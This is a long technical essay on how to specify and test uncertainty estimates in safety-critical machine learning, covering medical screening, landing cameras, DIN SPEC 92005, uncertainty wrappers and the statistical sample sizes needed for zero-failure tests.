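The best threshold depends on who reviews the cases and how much time they have, even when the network's estimates stay the same. A specialist who is short of time should get only the 100 very doubtful cases. Handing those same cases to the generalist is worse than handing over none. The generalist should get only the 200 doubtful cases, which would reduce the total to 49 errors. No threshold on the network's uncertainty can select only these cases, because any threshold that includes them also includes the very doubtful ones. Handing over the 200 doubtful cases avoids only 8 errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error is more than 25 times as bad as a handover.

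In real use, the cases an AI hands over to people also differ from the usual mix. RSNA reports that in the Dutch mammography study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Dense tissue can hide tumours from radiologists too, so their average accuracy across all women may overstate how well they read these mammograms.

Several recent methods drop the assumption that the person's performance is constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes performance depend on accumulated workload and sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases that people decide. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the number of available experts is limited, so the penalty for a handover depends on how busy they are. These methods still need realistic data on human decisions. Jabbour's results suggest that decisions collected without AI may not predict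 what people do after a handover.

### How many alarms are too many?

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a live screening service in which an AI flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human review, leading to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. Reviewers examined 122 flagged cases for each cancer found, which takes about two hours at the usual reading time of 59 seconds per case. A stricter threshold would have flagged 449 fewer cases and missed one of the 11 cancers. The flags came from the AI's assessment of cancer, not from an uncertainty estimate, but an uncertainty threshold involves the same trade-off between review time and missed cancers.

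Each alarm can also create work later. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would increase the associated work from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. This would exceed the time saved by replacing one of two screen readers with AI.

For a pilot, the number of alarms per approach matters more than the rate per image. The residual test in the previous section used a threshold that gives one false alarm per 1,000 images. At 10 images per second, that would average 1.5 false alarms in a 150-second approach. Pilots would soon learn to ignore the warnings, or would abandon many good approaches.

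### When the estimate is a sentence

A language model can state its confidence in text, for example "I am fairly certain" or "90% confident". It generates these words the same way as the rest of its answer, and ordinary training on text does not make a stated percentage match how often such answers are right. Testers can't check the calibration of "fairly certain" until someone assigns it a range of probabilities.

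Savage and colleagues (2025), cited in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), found that language models were consistently overconfident when they stated their confidence on questions of diagnosis and treatment. Agreement among repeated answers to the same question was a better guide. Those models were of the GPT-4 generation and are now old, but the problem has not disappeared. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper titled "Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses". Calibration can change with every new model and type of question, so developers have to measure it again each time. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues used the average rating from three models of different families instead of relying on ChatGPT's own statement.

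Models also seem to have trouble considering several possible diagnoses at once. In a study by Succi and colleagues, reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at maintaining a broad list of possible ones. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

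Readers also infer confidence from other features of an answer, such as its citations. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the model was right on 93% of questions when at least one citation supported its answer and on 66% when none did, so citations were a useful signal. But they also made wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians who were initially right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small. The physicians also judged the support themselves, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

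### Requirements for the person and the system together

The first requirement is that the person can understand the estimate. The display should show which event a number refers to and, where possible, how the system performed on similar cases. "Wrong in 12 of 100 similar cases" is easier to interpret than "uncertainty 0.57". For a pilot, a single warning with a prescribed response may be better than any number. Clinicians interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information relevant to their task and an uncluttered screen.

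A limit on alarms should cap how many the person receives, for instance per hour, per shift or per approach. It also needs a minimum share of dangerous errors that the alarms must catch, because a system that never raises an alarm would meet the limit.

Finally, developers should test people and the system together and compare the results with people working alone. They must include cases where the AI is confident but wrong, and report missed problems and false alarms separately. Overall accuracy would have hidden the main effects in both the pharmacist study and the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

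Such tests can be expensive and slow. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with AI risk scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The rate of interval cancers, which appear between two screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026). Recruitment began in April 2021 (*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*), but these results came out only in January 2026. A manufacturer may replace its network several times in such a period.

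Smaller studies can use simulated AI outputs so that their findings about a display don't depend on one network. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a planned trial in which 100 clinicians will assess eight written cases with simulated predictions, half of them misleading, with and without 95% intervals. After a software update, developers could then repeat the statistical tests and check that the alarm rate and types of error are still within the range studied. But people may behave differently when errors are rare and a real patient is at risk, so developers would also need to monitor decisions in use.

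The objection is therefore a strong reason not to repeat a trial like MASAI for every update, but a weak reason to require no testing with people at all, since the pharmacist study needed only 30 participants for about an hour each.

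## How can a requirement be written so that a test can decide it?

People who order a system rarely ask for a coverage guarantee or an overbound. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a more likely demand, that a network must not segment a CT scan (divide it into regions such as organs) unless it is 99.5% certain. No test can decide whether a network meets this requirement, even though the number seems exact.

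One problem is defining what counts as a correct output. A CT slice usually has 512 × 512 pixels. If 99.5% of them must be right, about 1,300 may be wrong, which is enough to miss a round tumour 41 pixels across, or nearly 3 cm at a common pixel size of 0.7 mm. If instead the whole outline must be right, the system will refuse almost every scan, because the borders of organs are blurred and two radiologists won't draw them identically.

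"Certain" is ambiguous too. If it refers to the confidence that the network states, an overconfident network complies by stating 0.995. If it refers to how often the network is right, the demand also has to specify:

- which patients and scanners count, and whether 99.5% applies to each group or to the average
- whose outline counts as the truth
- how many scans the test needs
- how many scans the network may refuse, and who segments those.

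Another of their examples, from factory inspection, is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products may leave the plant with a defect. This is much closer to a requirement, because inspectors can count defective products. But if only 1 in 20,000 products has a defect before inspection, a network that approves every product complies.

### From a demand to a set of tests

Sicking and colleagues, who worked at Fraunhofer, Volkswagen and the University of Bonn, propose five steps.

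1. Collect the demands and describe the conditions in which the estimate must work.
2. Turn each measurable demand into a description of the data, a measure and a threshold.
3. Choose a method of estimating uncertainty that suits the demands.
4. Decide how thoroughly to test each of them.
5. Run the tests and combine the results. If they fail or conflict, revise the tests or the method.

The conditions in the first step are usually broader for the uncertainty estimate than for the network itself. A landing network may only have to find the runway in good weather, but its uncertainty estimate should also be right in fog, which means it should be large there. The researchers suggest describing these conditions twice, once by ranges of properties such as lighting and once by a collection of scenes that lie inside, outside or on the border of the conditions. Comparing the two descriptions can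 reveal contradictions.

The proposed checklist for the second step has ten categories. Three concern quality: calibration, calibration within parts of the data, and usefulness for the task at hand. One covers the evidence behind a method, and another covers whether the method can attribute uncertainty to a source. Four are technical, such as low computing time and little loss of accuracy, and the last covers anything specific to the application.

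Their example is a car that may overtake a cyclist only if it is highly certain that it will stay at least 1 metre away throughout. The data description calls for images with at least one cyclist, mostly on urban roads and at short distances. One could complete the example by adding a measure, such as the share of manoeuvres in which the true distance falls below the car's stated lower bound, and setting a threshold for it, such as 1 in 1,000.

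The choice of measure determines which mistakes count most. Suppose errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre. An estimate of 0.5 metres worsens the expected logarithmic score by 0.81, while an estimate of 2 metres worsens it by only 0.32. The logarithmic score therefore penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, which the expected calibration error does not. Thresholds are harder to choose. Sicking and colleagues concede that deriving one from a tolerable collision rate is "an inevitably qualitative process" that requires many assumptions.

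Practical constraints limit the choice of method. If a supplier delivers the network as a sealed component, engineers can only add something before or after it. If computing time is short, an ensemble may not be feasible. *An Application-Oriented Process Model for Selecting Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a structured selection process for product engineering, on the grounds that no single algorithm is best for every task.

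Testing has four levels. Technical tests check, for example, that the system flags a negative standard deviation and that the slowest estimates still arrive in time. Global tests measure average quality on familiar and unfamiliar data. Tests on subsets cover the worst cases, changes along one dimension such as a pedestrian's distance, and difficult scenes such as the exit of a tunnel. They can also use a search algorithm to find inputs with bad estimates. The remaining tests cover the application's other needs, such as equally good estimates for different groups of people.

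The last step is the weakest because it allows an argument for approval even if some tests fail. Anyone who writes that argument after seeing the results can excuse almost any failure. The paper suggests useful safeguards elsewhere, such as having experts formulate criteria independently and hiding some test cases from the developers. It illustrates the steps with examples but doesn't take one system through all of them, so it offers no evidence of how well the process works.

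### A template

A data description, a measure and a threshold are a good start, but they don't say how sure the test result must be, how much the system may reject or what happens after a rejection. For an estimate that consists of a standard deviation σ, the core of a fuller requirement is

P(|error| > *k* · σ | condition *c*) ≤ α for every listed *c*, shown at confidence 1 − δ.

Here *k* is the factor that turns σ into an error bound, α is the limit on how often the error may exceed that bound, and δ is the highest acceptable probability that a system that exceeds this limit passes the test. The table fills in the template for a hypothetical landing camera. The aircraft uses a camera output only if 4σ is at most 10 metres.

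| Part | Landing camera |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | The aircraft's sideways distance from the runway's centre line, in metres, checked against a reference accurate to 0.1 metres |
| Population and conditions | Approaches to runways 30 to 60 metres wide, from 3 km to 500 metres before the runway, in three conditions: by day with visibility above 10 km, by day with 5 to 10 km, and by night with more than 10 km |
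| Bad event | During an approach, at least one output that the aircraft uses has an error above 4σ |
| Limit | 1% of approaches in each condition |
| Statistical confidence | 95% |
| Test procedure | 473 independent approaches per condition, none of them used in development, with at most one bad event per condition and no second attempt |
| Retention | In each condition, the aircraft uses at least 90% of the outputs whose error is at most 10 metres |
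| Response | If 4σ exceeds 10 metres or the conditions are not on the list, the system stops using the camera and alerts the pilot within 1 second. If service records show that bad events exceed the limit, the operator switches the camera off in that condition until it passes a new test |

In symbols, the example requires P(max |error|/σ > 4 | *c*) ≤ 0.01, where the maximum is over all outputs the aircraft uses in one approach. The 1% is only illustrative, since a real limit has to come from the tolerable accident rate. If the true rate of bad events in some condition is 1%, the camera has just under a 5% chance of passing the test in that condition.

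Because the camera must pass in all three conditions, a camera that is above the limit in any of them also has at most a 5% chance of approval. If the authority instead approved each condition separately and wanted 95% confidence in all its approvals together, it would need to divide the 5% among the conditions, as Patel and Jung recommend for arguments that rely on several outcomes.

Leaving out any of the eight parts can let a bad camera pass. If the requirement doesn't specify the quantity, the supplier can test the runway corners in pixels. The standard deviation may be right for each corner but much too small for the aircraft's position, because the corners' errors are correlated. If the requirement doesn't specify the conditions, the supplier can test by day. A camera with bad events in 0.2% of day approaches and 5% of night approaches would pass a test of 473 day approaches about three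 times in four, but would almost never pass the same test at night.

A testable requirement defines a bad event and limits how often it may occur. If the event is undefined, the supplier can instead report how well the estimate ranks errors, even if it understates all of them tenfold. The supplier can also find bad events in 3% of approaches and call that rate low if the requirement sets no limit.

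Statistical confidence matters because a short test proves little. A camera that has bad events in 5% of approaches still has a 36% chance of completing 20 approaches without one. Even a sophisticated method has to be tested, because nothing guarantees that a deep-learning model of another model's errors represents the actual errors (*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, 2025). The test procedure also has to rule out repeated attempts, since a camera with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

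A camera that reports a standard deviation of 100 metres for every image never causes a bad event, because the aircraft never uses its estimates. Only the retention limit excludes this camera. If the requirement prescribes no response to high uncertainty, a system can correctly report an uncertainty of 100 metres and still let the autopilot use the position. Ruggieri and Pugnana list four possible responses in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*: giving no output, switching to another model, handing over to a human expert, and informing the user. Informing the user is the weakest for a landing aircraft, because by itself it doesn't stop the autopilot from using the position.

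### What formal specification adds

A formal specification states requirements in a mathematical language, so that engineers can check by calculation whether the requirements are compatible. An assume-guarantee contract is a formal specification for a component. It lists what the component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold.

The landing camera's contract could assume one of the three listed conditions and guarantee that at most 1% of approaches contain a bad event. The flight-path planner's contract could assume that no error exceeds 4σ and guarantee that the aircraft then leaves its safe corridor in at most 0.1% of approaches. Together, the two contracts limit departures from the corridor to at most 1.1% of approaches, whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent.

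Comparing contracts can expose a mismatch before any flight. If the camera's guarantee covers 99% of images but the planner needs a bound for complete approaches, the contracts are incompatible. Another component must also guarantee the camera's assumption that visibility is above 5 km.

Probabilistic temporal logic adds the order and timing of events. Suppose a filter can bridge two bad images in a row but not three. For an approach with 100 images, the requirement might be

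P≤0.001 [ F≤100 (three bad images in a row) ],

where F≤100 means "at some point within 100 images". The formula limits the probability of such a run to 1 in 1,000. A program called a model checker can calculate whether a model of the system satisfies it.

The result depends on how likely one bad image is to be followed by another. If 1% of images are bad and the errors are independent, three in a row occur in about 1 approach in 10,000, which is well within the limit. At the same 1% rate, if each bad image has a 90% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur in about 8 approaches in 100. The logic can distinguish these two cameras, which a per-image requirement cannot do, but the 90% has to come from recorded approaches.

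Logic cannot supply the meaning of the words in its formulas. A formula can specify what must happen when a pedestrian is within 20 metres, but it treats "pedestrian" as a fact that is either true or false. Someone still has to decide whether the word covers a person on a scooter, a child in a pram or a cyclist pushing a bicycle. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which is largely why a neural network is needed.

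"Fog" is easier, because meteorologists define it as visibility below 1 km, which instruments can measure. But an instrument beside the runway may miss a bank of fog between the runway and the aircraft. Sicking and colleagues consider any description of such complex conditions inherently approximate and incomplete.

In practice, testers replace "fog" with a measurement and "pedestrian" with written rules for the people who label the images. They should also measure how often those people disagree. If two labellers disagree on 1% of images, comparing the network's output with one labeller's answers can hardly show an error rate of 0.1%.

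### What DIN SPEC 92005 contains

One published document deals specifically with these questions. The German standards organisation DIN (2024) issued DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence - Uncertainty quantification in machine learning*, which is free of charge. According to the AI Standards Hub, a consortium developed the document, and it gives general guidance and requirements for research, development and use. It will serve as a basis for an international standard, according to IABG's company web page *safe autonomous driving*.

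The document begins with terms, including an ontology of how they relate to each other. It refers to existing standards on statistics, AI, measurement uncertainty and the risks of medical devices. The research institute Fraunhofer IESE, which helped to write the document, points to earlier work by Kläs and Vollmer for the classification of the sources of uncertainty. They distinguish the network's general limitations, poor input such as an image blurred by rain, and use outside the intended scope. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty appear in an annex marked "informative", which in standards means that it contains no binding requirements.

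The clause on requirements and recommendations has twelve headings:

- system dependencies
- situation awareness
- sources
- factors
- separation of concerns
- agnosticism
- statistical confidence
- calibration
- overconfidence
- interpretability of the results
- explainability of the approach
- system integration.

IESE's own research uses some of these terms. There, a situation-aware estimate depends on the current circumstances, and separation of concerns means that something other than the network estimates the uncertainty. An agnostic method works with any network.

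Listing overconfidence separately from calibration makes sense because overconfidence is usually the more dangerous error. "Statistical confidence" and "system integration" roughly match the confidence and response parts of the template. No heading mentions retention or a test procedure.

Two use cases illustrate the requirements. In the first, a drone detects its landing pad in camera images and combines the uncertain detections with other sensor data. Plots compare the drone's estimated state and uncertainty with and without those detections. The second is traffic sign recognition with an uncertainty wrapper, the method described below.

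Another informative annex gives the common measures of calibration, and methods for correcting it, as examples. DIN SPEC 92005 is meant for every use of machine learning, so it can't specify the error rate allowed for a particular drone or car. Users have to take the limit, the required confidence and the list of conditions from their own safety analysis. Two suppliers could therefore both refer to DIN SPEC 92005 and still promise very different levels of safety.

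The overlap with IESE's research is a reason for some caution. Michael Kläs, who helped develop the uncertainty wrapper, was deputy chairman for the document and calls himself "somewhat biased" when recommending it. Several headings name properties that he and his colleagues present as advantages of wrappers. These may well be useful, but they are not all equally important for safety. Agnosticism, for example, mainly helps a developer who expects to replace the network.

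### The uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper reverses the template by reporting an upper limit for the error rate in the current condition, rather than testing whether the error rate in each condition is below a given limit. Kläs and Sembach introduced the method in 2019. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how it works.

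1. Experts list factors that could affect the network's errors, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and a way to measure each. A rain sensor or a second network can detect rain, for instance.
2. An algorithm builds a decision tree from cases in which the network was right or wrong. Each branch asks about one factor, so that every leaf at the end contains cases with a similar error rate.
3. Developers count the network's errors in each leaf on separate data that represent the intended use.
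4. They replace the observed error rate with an upper bound at a chosen confidence.
5. A separate part estimates the probability that the system is outside its intended scope, for example from its GPS position.

In use, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current conditions and combines that leaf's bound with the probability from step 5. The network can remain a black box. The table shows three invented leaves.

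| Leaf | Cases | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.33% |
| Day, rain | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Night | 200 | 0 | 0% | 2.3% |

The night leaf has the lowest observed error rate but the highest upper bound on the error probability, because it contains only 200 cases. A system that accepts outputs only when this bound is at most 1% would use the network only on dry days. This is cautious, but the reason is clear and can be addressed by collecting more data at night.

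The 99% confidence applies to each leaf separately. With 20 leaves and independent data, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 18%. Each bound also applies only to the average over its leaf, so it can hide the effect of a factor that the tree leaves out, such as a dirty lens that no sensor detects.

The sharp boundaries between leaves are another drawback. A pedestrian at 15.1 metres may get a very different uncertainty from one at 14.9 metres. This doesn't invalidate the statistics, but the jump is unintuitive and makes the estimate sensitive to noise in the measured distance. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated scenes with pedestrians. All five softened the jumps, and random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising by the Brier score. But they were harder to interpret and slower. In some alternatives, an input can belong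 partly to every leaf, so explaining one estimate from a tree with eight levels could mean examining 256 leaves.

### Wrappers in a blood test

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested wrappers on flow cytometry, which identifies blood cells by how they scatter light and glow under a laser. Small networks predicted whether each cell was a lymphocyte, a type of white blood cell, and whether it belonged to one of three subtypes. The data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured events per donor, mostly single cells. Some wrappers used other factors besides the measured intensities, such as how many similar cells the sample contained.

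The results again show why a requirement must specify its measure. For natural killer cells, one of the subtypes, the networks were wrong on about 0.7% of cells.

| Wrapper for natural killer cells | Brier score | Overconfidence part |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.00511 | 0.00014 |
| All promising factors, one tree | 0.00438 | 0.00010 |
| All promising factors, separate trees for positive and negative results | 0.00429 | 0.00024 |

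Of the three versions, the one with separate trees has the best Brier score but is also the most overconfident. The version with one tree seems preferable for a safety requirement.

The researchers also turned the estimates for single cells into a range for the count in the whole sample. Suppose a network labels 10,000 cells as lymphocytes, each with an error probability of 1%, and rejects 5,000 others, each with an error probability of 2%. The lower end of the range subtracts the 100 cells expected to be wrongly labelled, which gives 9,900 lymphocytes. The upper end adds the 100 expected to be wrongly rejected, which gives 10,100. In the study, samples that the networks clearly got wrong tended to get wider ranges, which usually contained the true value.

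In some samples, however, the range was too narrow despite the 99% confidence level. Jöckel and colleagues suspect this is because cells from one sample aren't independent. The calibration data contained 2.3 million cells but only 33 donors. If none of 33 donors shows a given problem, the 99% upper bound on the share of people who have it is still 13%. The researchers consider it nearly impossible in practice to collect enough samples for independent data on cells. A requirement could at least state the confidence in terms of donors, which would make it clear when there are too few of them.

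In another sample, the network appeared to be wrong, but the researchers attributed the mismatch to errors in the manual classification used as ground truth. A test against that classification would have counted correct outputs as errors.

A wrapper gives the probability that a single answer is wrong, while conformal prediction gives a set of answers. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared these two methods and an ordinary one built into the network. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. Combining the wrapper with conformal prediction worked best for adjusting the size of the sets to the difficulty of the case and for maintaining coverage under different conditions. This suggests using them together, although the wrapper's own developers made the comparison.

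### Does the method fit the purpose?

A requirement can be complete and still apply to the wrong quantity. In *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, Trivedi and Nord (2025) argue that researchers often calculate the uncertainty of one thing and use it to support conclusions about another, a mistake they call construct drift. They write about machine learning in science, but the same mistake is easy to make in safety work.

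Researchers who predict molecular properties often report the variance between the predictions of an ensemble's networks as epistemic uncertainty, but they rarely test whether intervals based on it have the right coverage. Prediction intervals for battery life may have the right coverage on test data without accounting for how operating conditions change over time. In medicine, a conformal method can reach its target coverage over all patients without explaining why its intervals are wider for kidney patients.

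Trivedi and Nord want researchers to declare what they are estimating, which decision it serves, what kind of uncertainty they report and what justifies it. They would then check whether theory supports the estimate, whether it holds up in tests, and whether it is consistent with what is known about the subject, such as physical laws. For a landing camera, the last check could use the known shape of the runway.

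They call the problem widespread but support this with examples rather than a count of how often it occurs. A good practical reply is that if a test measures the property the system needs, it hardly matters what the number was meant to express. An ensemble's variance that passed the landing camera test would be good enough for those three conditions, even if nobody could say whether it was epistemic. The complaint about kidney patients is also a weak objection for safety, because a limit on misses in that group doesn't require an explanation, though one would be useful for repairing the system.

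The argument is much stronger for errors too rare to appear in tests. A test with 473 approaches per condition provides almost no evidence about errors that occur once in a million approaches, so any claim about them depends on the method's assumptions. If a method assumes that errors have a certain distribution, engineers can at least partly examine that assumption. The variance of an ensemble includes no comparable assumption about rare errors, so a supplier who uses it to set a bound for them has no justification for the bound.

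## How much data does it take to show that a requirement is met?

The landing camera in the previous section had to pass a test of 473 approaches in each condition. That number depends on the limit on the rate of bad events, the required confidence and the number of bad events the test allows.

### A test without failures

Suppose a system's true failure rate is exactly at the limit α. One case then passes without a failure with probability 1 − α, and *n* independent cases all pass with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A system above the limit has an even smaller chance. If such a system may pass the test with probability at most δ, the test needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms reverses the inequality, because ln(1 − α) is negative:

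*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and *n* is roughly 3/α. The table also gives the numbers for tests that allow one or two failures, which follow from the binomial distribution.

| Limit | No failure allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

A limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many cases, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds only about 50%. Engineers also need separate data for selecting a rejection threshold and for testing it. For a limit of 1 in 100, Patel and Jung calculate that selection requires at least 299 independent cases and testing another 368. Testing requires more because they allow a one-sided error probability of only 2.5%.

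A system that meets the limit can still fail the test. If the limit is 1 in 100 and the true rate is 1 in 200, the system gets through 299 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. Even with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, it fails the test about one time in four. At that rate, it would pass the longer test that allows one failure 92% of the time, so the longer test suits a developer who expects an occasional failure.

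The developer has to choose the number of test cases in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 cases but will extend the test to 473 if one fails. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100 then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Each condition needs its own test cases. Suppose there are five conditions and the limit is 1 in 100. If the system must pass in all five to be approved, testing without failures requires 5 × 299 = 1,495 cases. If the authority approves each condition separately and divides the permitted 5% among them, each condition needs 459 cases, for a total of 2,295.

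### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand cases

A camera that takes 10 images per second produces 299 frames in about half a minute. An hour of video has 36,000 frames, which could be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 if the frames were independent. But that hour may show a single road on one dry afternoon. If the network can cope with that road, it will handle nearly all the frames correctly, and the results will provide almost no evidence about how it performs on other roads.

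The formula multiplies the probabilities of the individual cases, which is valid only if they are independent. In the extreme case, all frames of a recording are right or wrong together, and the recording counts as one case however long it is. Real recordings usually lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a rough correction that divides the number of frames by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of frames per recording and ρ the correlation between the errors of two frames in the same recording. The nuScenes validation data that Patel and Jung used contain about 6,000 annotated frames in 150 sequences, or 40 per sequence. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 1,200 independent frames. With 0.5, they are worth about 290, which is no longer enough for a limit of 1 in 100.

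The safe choice is to count whole sequences rather than frames, unless someone has shown that the frames are independent. The 150 sequences then fall well short of 299. Even 150 may be too high a count, because some sequences come from the same continuous drive and share the vehicle, the day and the weather, as Patel and Jung note.

Testers who count recordings need 299 sequences, which should come from 299 different drives. At about 20 seconds per nuScenes sequence, that is less than two hours of video. Rare conditions take longer if a team records at random. About one in six of the 150 sequences shows rain in daylight, so the team would need nearly 1,900 sequences to get 299 rainy ones. It can avoid most of this work by recording on rainy days, since the test for rain doesn't depend on how often it rains.

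### The nuclear industry's 95/95 criterion

Nuclear engineers have used the same formula for years to decide how many computer simulations of an accident they need. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor loses cooling water, and an emergency system must keep the fuel's metal cladding below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Engineers calculate the temperature with a simulation code whose inputs are uncertain. The US regulation (eCFR) requires "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits, but does not specify the probability.

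Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), accepts a probability of 95%, mainly for consistency with existing engineering practice. Its basic method assumes a normal distribution and adds two standard deviations, so it requires no separate confidence level.

The other 95 is the statistical confidence in a method named after the statistician Samuel Wilks. Engineers draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the code 59 times and take the highest temperature. The probability that all 59 results lie below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the highest result is at or above that percentile with slightly more than 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure bound with α = 5% and δ = 5%. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's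 popularity to its simplicity and good fit with existing regulation.

The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004) accepted a version from the manufacturer Westinghouse that uses 124 runs. It needs more runs because it bounds three outputs at once: the peak temperature and two measures of how much the cladding oxidizes. Showing a 5% limit when two failures are allowed also takes 124 cases. If engineers only want to know whether a run stays within all three limits, they can count any violation as a failure, and 59 runs without a failure are enough.

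The highest of 59 results can vary a lot from one set of runs to the next. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the procedure can easily give a higher value. A second set of 59 runs has a higher maximum half the time. They suggest a sign test instead, which counts how many runs stay below the limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, object that the method tends to put the 95th percentile much too high. Both objections are correct. With so few runs, the method controls the risk of underestimating the percentile but doesn't estimate it precisely.

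A 95/95 result also doesn't limit the worst-case error. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, simulated neural networks that run partly on optical hardware with small manufacturing errors. For two quantities in a heat exchanger, they compared 1,000 randomly drawn devices with one that a search algorithm selected for its large error. In all 39 networks, the selected device had a larger error than all 1,000 random ones, and therefore exceeded the 95/95 limit from 59 of them. This doesn't contradict the statistics, because such devices are rare and random tests measure how often errors exceed a limit. A search can show how large those errors can get.

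Neural networks are now replacing some simulation codes. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict 72 hours of a reactor accident in 5-minute steps. In about 3.8% of test scenarios, its predictions were worse than a constant average. The researchers calculated how far each prediction lay from the training data and used the original code for the more distant ones. The network was used for about 202 of 550 scenarios, and none of its predictions for these were worse than the constant average. If the 202 had been chosen at random, about 8 would be expected to be worse.

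By the zero-failure formula, 202 cases without a failure put the failure rate below 1.5% at 95% confidence. This is below the 5% allowed by the 95/95 criterion, but it covers only one type of accident at one type of plant, and only very bad predictions count as failures. Scenarios are the right unit to count. Counting all 864 time steps in each scenario would give about 175,000 "cases" and an absurd bound of 1 in 58,000.

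The nuclear precedent supports the form of such a requirement more than its numbers. The NRC found 95% high enough because the calculation already assumes a large pipe break together with the failure of a safety component. The remaining 5% applies only in that rare event. A landing camera is used on every approach, so a 5% failure rate would be far too high.

### Failures too rare to test

Aviation commonly requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

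The same problem arises with road vehicles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for US drivers in 2013. An automated vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe, and 27.5 billion miles to show that it is a hundred times safer. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued more generally that some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can show that they are.

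An uncertainty estimate has a less extreme target, but testing it requires errors by the network. In the invented radar example, the estimate could miss at most 1 dangerous error in 1,000. To show this, testers would need 2,995 independent dangerous errors, and the estimate would have to flag them all. The network made one such error in 1,000 outputs, so testers would have to examine about 3 million independent outputs to find that many, and more if the network made dangerous errors less often.

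### Ways round the limit, and what they assume

Testers can reduce the data they need by dividing the claim between two channels. If a camera and a second sensor each fail in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches and their failures are independent, both fail in at most 1 in a million. Testers can show each rate with 2,995 approaches, instead of 3 million for the combined system. This reduction depends on the assumption of independence, which is often false (see the section on accident limits). Checking the assumption directly would require counting joint failures, which again takes about 3 million approaches.

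Another approach counts what engineers already know before the test. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. The choice of distribution is hard to justify and can decide the outcome when failures are rare. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some goal ε. The method then considers every distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

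θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ], for *p* > ε.

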